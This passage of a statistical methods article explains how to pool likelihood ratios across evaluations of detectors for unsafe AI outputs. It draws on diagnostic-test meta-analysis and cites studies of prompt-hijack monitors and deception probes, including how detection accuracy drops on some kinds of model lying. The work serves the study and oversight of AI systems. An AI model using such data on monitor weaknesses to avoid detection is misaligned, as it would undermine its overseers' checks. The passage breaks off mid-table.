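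In one review of AI for detecting tuberculosis, 32 of 33 studies were at high risk of bias because they treated a human reading of the chest X-ray as the truth, without a laboratory culture to confirm it. An AI judge that reads the same text as the detector raises a similar concern. Jayakumar and colleagues also warn that excluding blurry images can inflate accuracy. Dropping outputs on which labellers disagree could likewise inflate a detector's accuracy. Jayakumar and colleagues call for a version of QUADAS designed for AI, partly because overlap between training and test data can make a system look more accurate than it is.

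QUADAS-3, the new version of the general tool, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of the study as a whole. This suits AI papers, which often report results for many combinations of model, threshold and test set. In Abbasi and colleagues' study, for example, the AgentDrift results for AlignmentCheck and for the text classifier should get different ratings. *QUADAS-3* (2026) also replaces the "flow and timing" domain with one called "analysis".

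### When not to pool

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety but did not calculate a pooled estimate. They judged that the benchmarks, assumptions about attackers, AI judges and theoretical frameworks varied too much for one to be meaningful. They also avoided comparing numbers across papers when differences in procedure changed the quantity being estimated.

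Their review covers far more than detectors, so a collection of very similar guard evaluations might not have this problem. But their second point applies to several of the differences above. An LR+ for completed hijacks and an LR+ for attempted attacks estimate different quantities, so collecting more data won't make them converge.

Refusing to pool also has drawbacks. Many evaluations contain few unsafe outputs, so their individual estimates of LR− are imprecise. Without a combined estimate, readers may make an informal one or rely on whichever result they saw last. These are reasons to pool within narrow groups of evaluations that test the same version of a detector at the same threshold and use the same unit and definition of "unsafe".

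The AlignmentCheck results are plausible to pool for Llama but not for Claude. Converting the published intervals for precision into likelihood ratios gives Llama an LR+ of 3.4 to 4.4 on AgentDrift and 3.7 to 8.0 on AgentDojo. A pooled value between 4 and 5 would describe both fairly. For Claude, the intervals are 2.5 to 3.1 on AgentDrift and 12 to 71 on AgentDojo. Averaging Claude's two estimates on a log scale gives an LR+ of about 8, which is far too high for AgentDrift and too low for AgentDojo. Overlapping intervals are only weak evidence that two evaluations agree, and the statistical measures in the next section need more than two evaluations to be informative.

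Even a group limited to deception evaluations may be too broad to pool. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested deception probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets. A standard probe had an AUROC of 0.984 on a dataset where the model had instructions to lie, but 0.374 on one where it lied under pressure about facts it knew. The best single probe averaged 0.721 across the datasets, compared with 0.797 when the researchers used the best probe for each. The 0.797 is an upper limit because they chose those probes after seeing the results. The study is about designing probes, but it suggests that reviewers should separate kinds of deception before pooling.

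Reviewers should define their groups before they see the likelihood ratios, since groups chosen afterwards can make almost any set of results look consistent. Many groups will then contain only one or two evaluations. For those, a table listing each result with its threshold, its safe examples and its definition of "unsafe" is more useful than a pooled number.

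## Pooling likelihood ratios across evaluations

Once reviewers have a group of comparable evaluations, they need the four counts in each evaluation's two-by-two table. These counts determine both the likelihood ratios and their uncertainty. Many papers on detectors report precision and recall instead, so reviewers often have to reconstruct the counts before pooling.

### Recovering the counts

A reviewer can calculate a detector's actual LR+ by putting its measured precision, P, and the unsafe share of its test set, π, into the earlier formula for the LR+ needed to reach a target precision. If they also know the recall and the number of outputs tested, they can rebuild the whole table.

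1. Multiply the number of outputs by π to get the number of unsafe ones.
2. Multiply that by the recall to get the true positives.
3. Multiply the true positives by (1 − P) / P to get the false positives.
4. Find the other two cells by subtraction.

Medical data with published counts show how well this works. *Meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy studies with multiple thresholds for data integration* lists results for blood tests for prostate cancer. In one study, 175 of 187 patients with the disease tested positive, as did 333 of 813 without it, so the precision is 0.344 and the recall 0.936. Starting from those rounded figures, the steps give 175 true positives and 334 false positives, one more false positive than the actual count, but LR+ is still 2.3.

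Khatri and colleagues leave out π. They tested their probe on AEGIS 2.0, a set of about 26,000 labelled interactions with a tenth kept for testing. Its precision was 0.858 and its recall was 0.814. The table shows three possibilities for a test set of 2,600.

| Assumed unsafe share | True positives | Misses | False alarms | Correct clean results | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 847 | 193 | 140 | 1,420 | 9.1 | 0.20 |
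| 50% | 1,058 | 242 | 175 | 1,125 | 6.0 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 1,270 | 290 | 210 | 830 | 4.0 | 0.23 |

LR+ more than doubles from the bottom row to the top, while LR− hardly changes. Since Khatri and colleagues used the dataset's own test split, a reviewer could count the labels in that split instead of guessing.

Rounding matters most for the best detectors. On WildJailbreak, another of the three datasets, the same kind of probe had a precision of 0.997. The unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.9965 to 0.9975, which puts LR+ between 285 and 399 if half the prompts were harmful.

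### When papers report only accuracy

A large meta-analysis shows that information is lost when papers report only accuracy. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of research on programs that detect lies in people's written or transcribed statements, excluding deception by AI models. It pooled accuracy because papers reported that measure most often, and had to drop 1,491 models whose papers didn't give it.

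The remaining 3,653 models had a pooled accuracy of 74.4% (95% interval 71.2% to 77.4%), adjusted to a test set with equal numbers of lies and truthful statements. Very different detectors can have this same accuracy.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy on a balanced set | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 0.498 | 74.4% | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.744 | 0.744 | 74.4% | 2.9 | 0.34 |
| 0.498 | 0.990 | 74.4% | 50 | 0.51 |

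The top and bottom rows differ in the same way as detectors A and B. A reader can't tell from twenty-five years of results which row the typical model resembles, unless someone goes back to the papers for the error rates.

On test sets where 90% of the statements belonged to one class, the fitted accuracy was 83.6%, which is lower than the 90% from always naming the larger class.

### Averaging each ratio separately

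The older way to pool likelihood ratios treats LR+ and LR− as two unrelated problems. Reviewers take the logarithm of each evaluation's LR+, average the logarithms, and convert the average back. They then do the same for LR−. The simplest version weights each evaluation by its precision:

weight = 1 / (standard error of the log ratio)²

Two hypothetical evaluations of one detector show how pooling can go wrong. Each has 100 unsafe outputs and 1,000 safe ones. The first uses a loose threshold, which gives a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.20. The second uses a strict threshold, which gives a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.01.

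| | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 4.75 | 0.063 |
| Strict threshold | 60 | 0.40 |
| Separate averages, weighted by precision | 5.3 | 0.35 |
| Separate averages, equal weights | 16.9 | 0.16 |
| Sensitivity and specificity averaged on the logit scale | 17.6 | 0.17 |

Precision-weighted pooling gives a worse result than either evaluation. The strict evaluation had only 10 false alarms, so its LR+ is imprecise and the loose evaluation gets 96% of the weight. For LR−, the loose evaluation had only 5 misses, so the strict evaluation gets 93% of the weight. The pooled result therefore mostly reflects the weaker ratio from each evaluation. An LR+ of 5.3 and an LR− of 0.35 imply a sensitivity of 69% at a false-positive rate of 13%, whereas in the strict evaluation the detector caught 60% of unsafe outputs at a false-positive rate of 1%.

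Weighting by precision alone assumes that both evaluations estimate the same true ratio, which is plainly false here. A random-effects average drops that assumption by adding the estimated variance between evaluations to each squared standard error before computing the weights. In this example the added variance is much larger than the squared standard errors, so the weights are nearly equal. The pooled LR+ is 16.6 and the pooled LR− is 0.17.

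*We should not pool diagnostic likelihood ratios in systematic reviews* (Zwinderman and Bossuyt, 2007) raises a deeper objection. A standard model that treats the two log ratios as jointly normal can give some probability to pairs of ratios that cannot occur. Both ratios come from the same pair of error rates, so each limits the other. If LR+ is above 1, the detector flags a larger share of unsafe outputs than of safe ones. It must then clear a smaller share of unsafe outputs than of safe ones, which puts LR− below 1. The two ratios therefore can't both be above 1.

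Zwinderman and Bossuyt examined three models that avoid the problem. They found all three so complicated that they recommend pooling sensitivity and specificity instead.

Impossible pairs matter little for strong detectors, since any LR+ above 1 is compatible with any LR− below 1. The lopsided weights in the table above are a bigger problem for those detectors. Impossible pairs do matter for detectors close to chance, such as the probes for malicious prompts that failed on new datasets. If the interval for LR+ runs from 0.8 to 1.8 and the interval for LR− from 0.7 to 1.2, a reader who picks a value from each could easily pick a pair that no detector can have.

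### The bivariate model

The two-level bivariate model pools sensitivity and specificity jointly, then calculates the likelihood ratios from the pooled values. *Performance of methods for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy with few studies* (Takwoingi, Guo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as one of the two recommended approaches for reviews in which each study supplies one sensitivity and one specificity.

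Within an evaluation, the counts vary by chance. If evaluation i has Uᵢ unsafe outputs and Sᵢ safe ones, then

flagged unsafe outputs ~ Binomial(Uᵢ, sensitivityᵢ)

cleared safe outputs ~ Binomial(Sᵢ, specificityᵢ)

Between evaluations, the true sensitivity and specificity also vary. The model describes this variation on the logit scale, where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Logits have no upper or lower limit, so a normal distribution can describe them without ever producing a sensitivity above 100%. Each evaluation's pair of logits comes from a bivariate normal distribution with five parameters:

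- the mean logit sensitivity and the mean logit specificity
- the variance of each between evaluations
- the correlation between them, which is usually negative if the evaluations used different thresholds

Software finds the parameter values that make the observed counts most likely. It then converts the two means back into a sensitivity and a specificity, which give LR+ and LR−. These are the ratios at the average operating point, not averages of the ratios from each evaluation.

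Suppose a fit to ten invented evaluations gives a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.95, so that LR+ is 16.8 and LR− is 0.17. The standard errors of the mean logits are 0.3 and 0.4, and their covariance is −0.06. The delta method, a standard approximation for the variance of a calculated quantity, gives

var(log LR+) = (1 − sens)² × V₁ + spec² × V₂ + 2 × (1 − sens) × spec × C

var(log LR−) = sens² × V₁ + (1 − spec)² × V₂ + 2 × sens × (1 − spec) × C

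Here V₁ and V₂ are the squared standard errors and C is the covariance. For LR+ the three terms are 0.002, 0.144 and −0.018, so the standard error is 0.36 and the 95% interval runs from 8.3 to 34. For LR− they are 0.0635, 0.0004 and −0.0050, which gives an interval of 0.10 to 0.27. Almost all the uncertainty comes from specificity for LR+ and from sensitivity for LR−.

Reviewers can do all of this with existing software. *A Tutorial for Meta-Analysis of Diagnostic Tests for Low-Prevalence Diseases* (Pambabay-Calero, Bauz-Olvera and colleagues, 2020) describes the packages mada for R, MIDAS for Stata and MetaDAS for SAS. *Code for undertaking meta-analysis* (Takwoingi, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2023) provides code that accompanies Cochrane's handbook. Some programs approximate the binomial counts with a normal distribution, which works badly when cells are small, so it is worth checking that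 a program uses the counts themselves.

### How much the method changes the answer

Pooling sensitivity and specificity separately often gives nearly the same result as the bivariate model. *Identification of Regional Wall Motion Abnormalities by Emergency Physicians* pooled nine studies of how well emergency doctors spot abnormal movement of the heart wall. Separate pooling gave a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 85%, while the bivariate model gave 86% and 85%. LR+ is therefore 5.9 with separate pooling and 5.7 with the bivariate model, and LR− is 0.14 and 0.16, respectively.

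The same holds for AlignmentCheck running on Llama, the best candidate for pooling in the previous section. Its two evaluations had similar error rates, and averaging either the ratios or the logits with equal weights gives an LR+ of 4.5 and an LR− of 0.15.

The methods give different results when false alarms are very rare. Takwoingi and colleagues reanalysed seven studies of CT scans for appendicitis, four of which had no false positives. The models they fitted gave similar estimates of sensitivity, specificity and LR−, but clearly different estimates of LR+, because small differences in specificity change LR+ a great deal when specificity is near 1. Many AI detectors have thresholds set for false-positive rates of 1% or less, so the choice of model matters for their pooled LR+ too.

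### A summary point or a summary curve

In the example with the loose and strict thresholds, every sensible way of averaging the two evaluations gives an LR+ of about 17 and an LR− of about 0.16. A detector with those ratios would catch about 84% of unsafe outputs with a false-positive rate of about 5%. Neither evaluation operated near that point. An operator who used the loose threshold and expected an LR+ of 17 would get one below 5.

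If the evaluations differ mainly because their thresholds differ, a summary curve is more useful. The other standard model, the hierarchical summary ROC model, describes each evaluation by a threshold and an accuracy, each of which varies between evaluations. As Pambabay-Calero and colleagues present it, its curve is

logit(sensitivity) = e^(−β) × logit(false-positive rate) + λ × e^(−β/2)

The parameter λ represents average accuracy, and β determines the shape of the curve. When β is 0, the diagnostic odds ratio is the same everywhere along the curve. Takwoingi and colleagues note that this model and the bivariate one are mathematically equivalent unless reviewers add covariates, so the choice between them depends mostly on which summary reviewers want to report.

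Drawing the curve exactly through the two invented evaluations gives a β of 0.23 and a λ of 4.5.

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 60 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 72% | 36 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 85% | 17 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 91% | 9.1 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 95% | 4.75 | 0.06 |

An operator can choose a tolerable false-positive rate and read off both likelihood ratios. Two evaluations are too few to estimate a real curve, and the middle rows are interpolated.

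A single summary point is better when all the evaluations used the same operating policy, such as a threshold set for 1% false positives, or when the detector returns a verdict that nobody can adjust. Using the same numerical cut-off is not enough, because its error rates can differ between evaluations. In the prostate-cancer data, two studies reported results for the same blood test at a cut-off of 10. The test caught 92% of cases with a false-positive rate of 63% in one study (LR+ 1.5), and 77% of cases with a false-positive rate of 30% in the other (LR+ 2.6).

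A curve can also mislead when the evaluations differ in something other than the threshold. AlignmentCheck running on Claude caught about the same share of attacked sessions on both benchmarks under the same decision rule, but raised far more false alarms on one of them. A curve through those two points would be almost flat, which would wrongly imply that an operator could remove most of the false alarms by tightening the threshold, without missing more attacks. The difference in false alarms came from the benchmarks, so an operator could not reproduce it by changing the threshold.

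### Prediction intervals

A confidence interval describes the average of the evaluations. Someone about to use a detector in a new setting needs to know what the next evaluation might find, and for that they need a prediction interval. On the logit scale a common formula is

mean ± t × √(variance between evaluations + squared standard error of the mean)

where t comes from a t distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are evaluations. Suppose that in the ten invented evaluations the standard deviation between evaluations is 0.8 for logit sensitivity and 1.0 for logit specificity.

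| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 | 0.42 to 0.97 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.61 to 0.996 |

More evaluations would shrink the confidence interval towards nothing. The prediction interval would stay wide, because the evaluations really do differ.

*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides a real and rather extreme example, although the models it reviews screened people rather than AI outputs. The review included 66 studies, eight of which had results comparable enough to pool. These eight tested whether GPT models could identify depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or suicide risk from material such as interview transcripts and clinical notes.

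From four estimates for GPT-4, the bivariate model gave a sensitivity of 0.83 (confidence interval 0.38 to 0.97, prediction interval 0.02 to 1.00) and a specificity of 0.77 (prediction interval 0.10 to 0.99). A new study could therefore find almost any sensitivity or specificity. The prediction intervals are wide partly because there are only four estimates, which makes t in the formula above 4.3 instead of the familiar 1.96.

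The review's likelihood ratios look much more precise than its sensitivity and specificity. For GPT-4, it reports an LR+ of 3.6 (interval 2.5 to 5.3) and an LR− of 0.23 (interval 0.11 to 0.47). These intervals are hard to reconcile with the one for sensitivity, which extends down to 0.38. At that sensitivity and the pooled specificity, LR− would be about 0.8, far outside its interval. The mismatch probably arose because Leung and colleagues' correction for small numbers of studies, the Hartung–Knapp adjustment, widened the intervals for sensitivity and specificity but not those for the ratios. Anyone relying only on the ratios would therefore be far too confident in the results.

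### Why I² misleads

Most meta-analyses report I², the estimated share of the variation between results that chance does not explain. It comes from Cochran's Q, which measures how far the results scatter relative to their standard errors:

I² = (Q − degrees of freedom) / Q

The specificity figures from Leung and colleagues show why a high I² does not necessarily mean that results differ a lot, though readers tend to take it that way.

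| Model | Pooled specificity | I² | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 82% | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| GPT-3 | 0.94 | 36% | 0.87 to 0.96 |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 95% | 0.10 to 0.99 |

GPT-3.5 has a much higher I² than GPT-3 but a much narrower prediction interval. Its I² is closer to that of GPT-4, whose specificity in a new study is unpredictable.

This is because I² estimates the proportion of the variation between results that is not due to chance, so it can rise with sample size even when the rates stay the same. Suppose two evaluations of a detector find false-positive rates of 1.0% and 1.4%. With 1,000 safe outputs in each, chance easily explains the gap and I² is 0%. With 100,000 in each, the gap is far larger than chance would produce and I² is 98%. Safe outputs are easy to collect, so evaluations of AI detectors will often have a very high I² for specificity even when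 their false-positive rates are close. However, a gap between 1.0% and 1.4% is not trivial on a likelihood-ratio scale.

Calculating I² separately for sensitivity and specificity also counts differences in threshold as unexplained variation. *Identification of Regional Wall Motion Abnormalities by Emergency Physicians* uses a bivariate I², which allows for the correlation between the two, and takes the result of 28.4% as support for consistent performance across studies. But the confidence interval for pooled specificity ran from 70% to 94%. If all nine studies had shared one true specificity, their 584 patients without the condition would have been enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points, so the studies must have differed considerably.

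### Several detectors tested on one dataset

AI papers typically run many detectors on the same test set. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), for example, gives false-positive rates for four detectors on one set of harmless prompts: 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 1.6% for its own method and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. At these rates, the highest possible LR+ ranges from about 45 to 1,000 depending on the detector, and an average over the four would not describe any of them accurately. Leung and colleagues fitted a separate model for each version of GPT for the same reason.

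Results from a shared dataset are also not independent. If its unsafe outputs are unusually blatant, every detector looks good. Suppose half of the variance between results comes from the dataset and half from everything else. A reviewer with results from twenty detectors on one dataset can then estimate average performance about as precisely as with results from two detectors, each tested on a different dataset. Treating the twenty results as independent would make the confidence interval about three times too narrow.

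Loconte and colleagues dealt with this by giving each dataset and each report its own random effect, an estimated shift up or down shared by its results. This widens the interval by roughly the right amount, but it can't correct an error that many results share. More than half of the reports they reviewed reused existing data, and 74 of the 289 used the same family of hotel reviews. Its genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and its fake ones from paid crowd workers, so a program could score well by learning where a text came from.

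A shared dataset helps when comparing detectors. Suppose detector X has a false-positive rate of 1% on an easy set of safe outputs and 10% on a hard one, while detector Y has rates of 2% and 20%. X's rate is half of Y's on both sets. But if one paper tested X only on the hard set and another tested Y only on the easy set, Y's rate would appear to be one-fifth of X's. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* describes the basic approach of fitting the bivariate model to each test separately and subtracting the averages. For AI detectors, reviewers should restrict that comparison to datasets on which both detectors ran, or use a model that keeps each dataset's pair of results together.

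### Few evaluations and empty cells

The bivariate model has five parameters, and estimating them takes more data than many reviews have. The correlation is the hardest to estimate. When Takwoingi and colleagues tried to fit the model to the seven appendicitis studies, the software failed to reach a solution. It failed again on six studies of CT scans for wrist fractures, which had only 44 fractures between them. Sensitivity was 100% in five of those studies, and specificity was 100% in all six.

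They then simulated meta-analyses of 5, 10 and 20 studies, with 20 to 200 patients in each, and compared seven models of decreasing complexity. Simpler models were valid when data were sparse. Their main fallback is to set the correlation to zero, which leaves two separate random-effects logistic regressions, one for sensitivity and one for specificity. Unlike averaging the log likelihood ratios separately, this still uses the binomial counts and can't produce an impossible pair. If the evaluations show no sign of differing beyond chance, reviewers can drop the random effects as well.

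Adding 0.5 to empty cells is the usual fix within one study, but it biases the result more in a meta-analysis. Suppose 100 evaluations each contain 20 unsafe outputs and the detector catches all of them. With 0.5 added, each evaluation has an estimated sensitivity of 20.5 / 21, or 97.6%. The pooled estimate is also 97.6%, with an interval of 96.9% to 98.2%. But the detector caught all 2,000 unsafe outputs, and if the evaluations share one miss rate, the rule of three puts sensitivity above 99.8%. More evaluations would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Models that use the binomial counts don't need this correction.

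### Explaining the differences

Reviewers who find that results vary can look for the reasons with meta-regression, which extends the bivariate model by letting the mean logits depend on features of the evaluation. For instance, the mean logit sensitivity could become μ + νZ, where Z is 1 for evaluations on data from a new source and 0 for the rest, and ν is the estimated effect of a new source.

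The regression's outcome should be sensitivity and specificity as a pair. *How does study quality affect the results of a diagnostic meta-analysis?* points out that older regressions used the diagnostic odds ratio, but a factor that raises sensitivity often lowers specificity, which may leave that ratio unchanged. A regression on that ratio would find no difference between detectors A and B.

The main limitation is the small number of studies. *Investigations of Heterogeneity in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Meta-Analysis* (Mischinger, Ernst et al., 2026) examined 100 medical meta-analyses from 2024, about a quarter of them on AI applications, and found a median of 10 primary studies. Cochrane's rule of thumb is at least ten studies for each feature tested as a source of variation, so a typical review could test one. Testing all seven differences between detector evaluations listed in the previous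 section would require 70 evaluations. Testing seven irrelevant features at the usual 5% level also gives a 30% chance that at least one will look significant. Choosing the features in advance helps, but of the 43 meta-analyses that looked for sources of variation and had a protocol, only 19 had fully specified that part of the analysis beforehand.

Even thousands of results don't prevent confounding. Loconte and colleagues estimated how accuracy depends on the way researchers decided which statements were lies. For labels based on weak indirect evidence, such as other people's impressions, the predicted accuracy was 12.8%, far below the 50% that guessing achieves on a balanced set. They warn against taking this estimate at face value. Nearly all such labels occurred in data collected from real online sources, so the regression couldn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of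 the source. Similarly, agent benchmarks tend to use programmed labels and chat benchmarks tend to use human or AI judges, so an analyst running a regression on a dozen of them could easily attribute the effect of one difference to the other.

### Evaluations that nobody published

Developers may never write up a new guard that performs badly, and may report only the best threshold for one that performs well. Pooled results would then be too favourable. The usual check looks for small studies with unusually good results, assuming that small studies with poor results are the most likely to go unpublished.

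That check works badly for likelihood ratios because the standard error depends on the ratio itself. The two invented evaluations with the loose and strict thresholds were the same size, but the standard error of log LR+ is 0.07 for the one with an LR+ of 4.75 and 0.33 for the one with an LR+ of 60. Having few false alarms makes the ratio both larger and less certain. On a plot of results against standard errors, this would look like publication bias. Plotting results against the number of outputs tested avoids this problem, though different thresholds can still produce patterns of their own. *Small-study effects on the hierarchical summary ROC curve* (2026) looks for trends in accuracy and in threshold separately.

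Tests for bias are uninformative when there are few studies. Leung and colleagues report p values of 0.79, 0.31 and 0.42 for their three models, but with four or five estimates each, even severe bias would probably go unnoticed. Loconte and colleagues ran no test because, they said, papers on machine learning rarely give p values. That reason is weak, since the standard methods need only an estimate and its precision, which they had already calculated. They took more useful precautions by including preprints and recording every model in each report instead of only the best one.

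Another approach is to estimate how much publication bias it would take to change the conclusion. *Nonparametric worst-case bounds for publication bias* (2024) calculates how far missing studies could move the summary curve, while *A likelihood-based sensitivity analysis for addressing publication bias in meta-analysis* (2024) builds the adjustment into a model of the exact counts. A rough estimate can be made by hand. If ten published evaluations have a geometric mean LR+ of 17 and five unpublished ones have a geometric mean of 4, the geometric mean of all fifteen is 10.5.

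### No meta-analysis of AI detectors yet

A search of arXiv for papers from June 2025 onward found no meta-analysis of detectors of unsafe AI outputs. The search did not cover PubMed, news or the wider web, so one may exist elsewhere. The closest match was *SoK* (2025), a review that classifies guardrails against jailbreaks by features such as when they intervene, which techniques they use, and whether they judge single words, whole texts or sessions. Those categories could help reviewers group evaluations for pooling, but the likelihood ratios would still have to come from the individual evaluations.

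## Judging when a clean result tells more than a flag

A detector has one likelihood ratio for a flag and another for a clean result, and an operator may want to know which result is more informative. The answer depends on whether we measure how far a result shifts the log odds that an output is unsafe, how much it changes the probability, or how much it adds to the information the detector provides on average. These measures can rank the two results differently for the same detector.

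### Three measures of information

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, so it adds the logarithm of the ratio to the log odds. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, calls this logarithm the "weight of evidence". In base 2, it is measured in bits. A ratio of 4 raises the log odds by two bits and a ratio of 1/4 lowers them by two bits, whatever the base rate.

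The change in probability is the difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities before and after the result. It depends on the base rate.

Expected information also counts how often each result occurs. Benish measures the information in a single result by its relative entropy. If π is the probability before the result and p the probability after it, then

information = p × log₂(p / π) + (1 − p) × log₂[(1 − p) / (1 − π)]

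The average of this over the two results, weighted by how often each occurs, is the mutual information, or the average reduction in uncertainty from the test.

A medical meta-analysis shows how the measures can diverge. *Diagnostic value of chest computed tomography imaging for COVID-19* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) pooled 20 studies with 9,004 patients. Chest CT had a sensitivity of 0.91, a specificity of 0.71, an LR+ of 3.1 and an LR− of 0.12. The table uses the paper's example of a patient with a 20% chance of infection before the scan. The information figures are calculated from the pooled results.

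| | Positive scan | Negative scan |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in log odds | +1.6 bits | −3.1 bits |
| Probability of infection afterwards | 44% | 3% |
| Change in probability | +24 points | −17 points |
| Information in one such result | 0.21 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Frequency of the result | 41% | 59% |
| Contribution to expected information | 0.09 bits | 0.11 bits |

The negative scan shifts the log odds almost twice as far as the positive one, but the positive scan changes the probability more, because a probability of 20% can fall by at most 20 percentage points. A positive result also provides slightly more information than a negative one, but negative results are more common and so contribute more information on average.

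A simple rule determines which result changes the probability more. The probabilities after a flag and after a clean result, weighted by how often each occurs, must average out to the base rate. Therefore

frequency of flags × rise after a flag = frequency of clean results × fall after a clean result

The rarer of the two results always changes the probability that an output is unsafe by more. When unsafe outputs are rare, a useful detector flags far fewer than half of all outputs, so a flag is more informative by this measure. The invented detector with an LR+ of 9 and an LR− of 1/9 shifts the log odds equally in both directions. At a base rate of 1%, though, a flag raises the probability by 7.3 percentage points and a clean result lowers it by only 0.9. Flags make up 11% of this detector's results and provide two thirds of the expected information.

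When a detector flags more than half of outputs, a clean result changes the probability that an output is unsafe more than a flag does. Doctors in the randomised trial *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* took a quiz about a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 50%. They saw its likelihood ratios, 1.8 and 0.2, and had to say whether the test was more useful for ruling a disease in or out. The predictive values in the quiz imply that about 21% of patients had the disease and 59% tested positive. A negative result lowered the probability of disease by about 16 percentage points and a positive one raised it by about 12, so "ruling out" is the right answer whether the test is judged by its likelihood ratios or by the change in probability.

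None of the three measures accounts for the stakes. Benish points out that learning of the death of a patient who had a 50% chance of survival provides one bit, the same as learning that a coin landed heads. According to *Fifty years of Shannon information theory*, Good and Card proposed information measures as substitutes for the costs and benefits of a diagnosis because those are hard to estimate. The shift in log odds is the most useful of the three measures for comparing evidence across settings.

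### When a clean result shifts the odds more

Write s for sensitivity and c for specificity. A flag multiplies the odds by s / (1 − c), and a clean result divides them by c / (1 − s). The clean result therefore shifts the odds more when

c / (1 − s) > s / (1 − c)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − s)(1 − c) gives

c(1 − c) > s(1 − s)

The quantity x(1 − x) shrinks as x rises from 0.5 to 1. If sensitivity and specificity both exceed 0.5, the inequality therefore holds exactly when sensitivity is higher than specificity.

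The rule also covers detectors with a sensitivity below 0.5, as long as they do better than chance. The difference between the two sides factors as

c(1 − c) − s(1 − s) = (s − c)(s + c − 1)

The last bracket is positive whenever the detector flags a larger share of unsafe outputs than of safe ones. The sign of the whole expression then depends only on whether s is larger than c.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a clean result shifts the odds more than a flag only if the detector catches more than 99% of unsafe outputs. A clean result also shifts the odds more for detector A, the invented first filter, which has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.81. Detector B has a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.99, so its flag shifts them more. For AlignmentCheck running on Llama, a clean result is slightly stronger than a flag, because its LR+ of 3.8 on AgentDrift multiplies the odds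 by 3.8, while its LR− of 0.20 divides them by 5.

A negative chest CT changes the odds more than a positive one, even at the unfavourable ends of Liu and colleagues' confidence intervals. There, a negative result divides the odds by 5.9 (an LR− of 0.17), while a positive result multiplies them by 4.4. However, those intervals describe an average of studies that applied different criteria to the scans. Liu and colleagues found a strong threshold effect and concluded that sensitivity and specificity should not be pooled on their own.

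Two of their studies differ in a way the average doesn't show. In a Chinese study, the scan was positive for 580 of 601 infected patients and 308 of 413 others, which gives an LR+ of 1.3 and an LR− of 0.14. In a French study, it was positive for 919 of 1,091 infected patients and 148 of 1,103 others, which gives an LR+ of 6.3 and an LR− of 0.18. A negative scan was much stronger evidence than a positive one in the Chinese study, but slightly weaker in the French one.

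Liu and colleagues also describe CT as close in accuracy to the reference test, citing an AUROC of 0.91. But if the chance of infection before the scan is 20%, more than half of positive scans would be false alarms. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the reference test misses cases, so some of these apparent false alarms may be real infections.

Medical students learn a cruder version of the rule as "SNOUT" (a sensitive test, when negative, rules a disease out) and "SPIN" (a specific test, when positive, rules it in). Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019) object in *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* that neither sensitivity nor specificity is enough alone. One of their examples is a shoulder test with a sensitivity of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.36. Its negative result shifts the odds more than its positive one, as the rule predicts, but the likelihood ratios are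 0.94 for a negative result and 1.03 for a positive one, so both are nearly worthless. The size of the ratios therefore needs checking even when it is clear which result is stronger.

### Rules of thumb and their limits

Conventional cutoffs are a quick way to judge the strength of a likelihood ratio. *Signs and symptoms of serious illness in adults with acute abdominal pain* (Tans, Struyf and colleagues, 2024) counted a sign as a useful warning if its LR+ was at least 5, and as useful for lowering suspicion if its LR− was below 0.2. These cutoffs are looser than the 10 and 0.1 mentioned earlier, which *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* calls "large and often conclusive".

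Baeyens and colleagues also repeat a shortcut for converting ratios into changes in probability. The last two columns compare the shortcut's estimates with the actual changes at a base rate of 1%, calculated for the weakest ratio in each band.

| LR+ | LR− | Label | Change according to the shortcut | Actual rise after a flag | Actual fall after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | Below 0.1 | Strong | At least 45 points | 8.2 points | 0.9 points |
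| 5 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Moderate | At least 30 points | 3.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 2 to 5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | Weak | At least 15 points | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |

Baeyens and colleagues limit the shortcut to base rates between 10% and 90%, which excludes most settings where unsafe outputs are rare. Even at a base rate of 10%, the shortcut cannot work for clean results, because a probability of 10% cannot fall by 45 points.

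The cutoffs also don't account for uncertainty. One of the signs that met Tans and colleagues' criteria had an estimated LR− of 0.0, with an interval from 0.00 to 3.55. A negative result could therefore rule out disease or make it more likely. Applying the cutoff to the upper end of the interval would have excluded this sign.

Operators can instead work out the LR− they need from the risk they are willing to accept. If r is the highest acceptable probability that a cleared output is unsafe, then

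required LR− = [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − π) / π]

| Base rate | LR− needed for 1 unsafe in 1,000 cleared outputs | LR− needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
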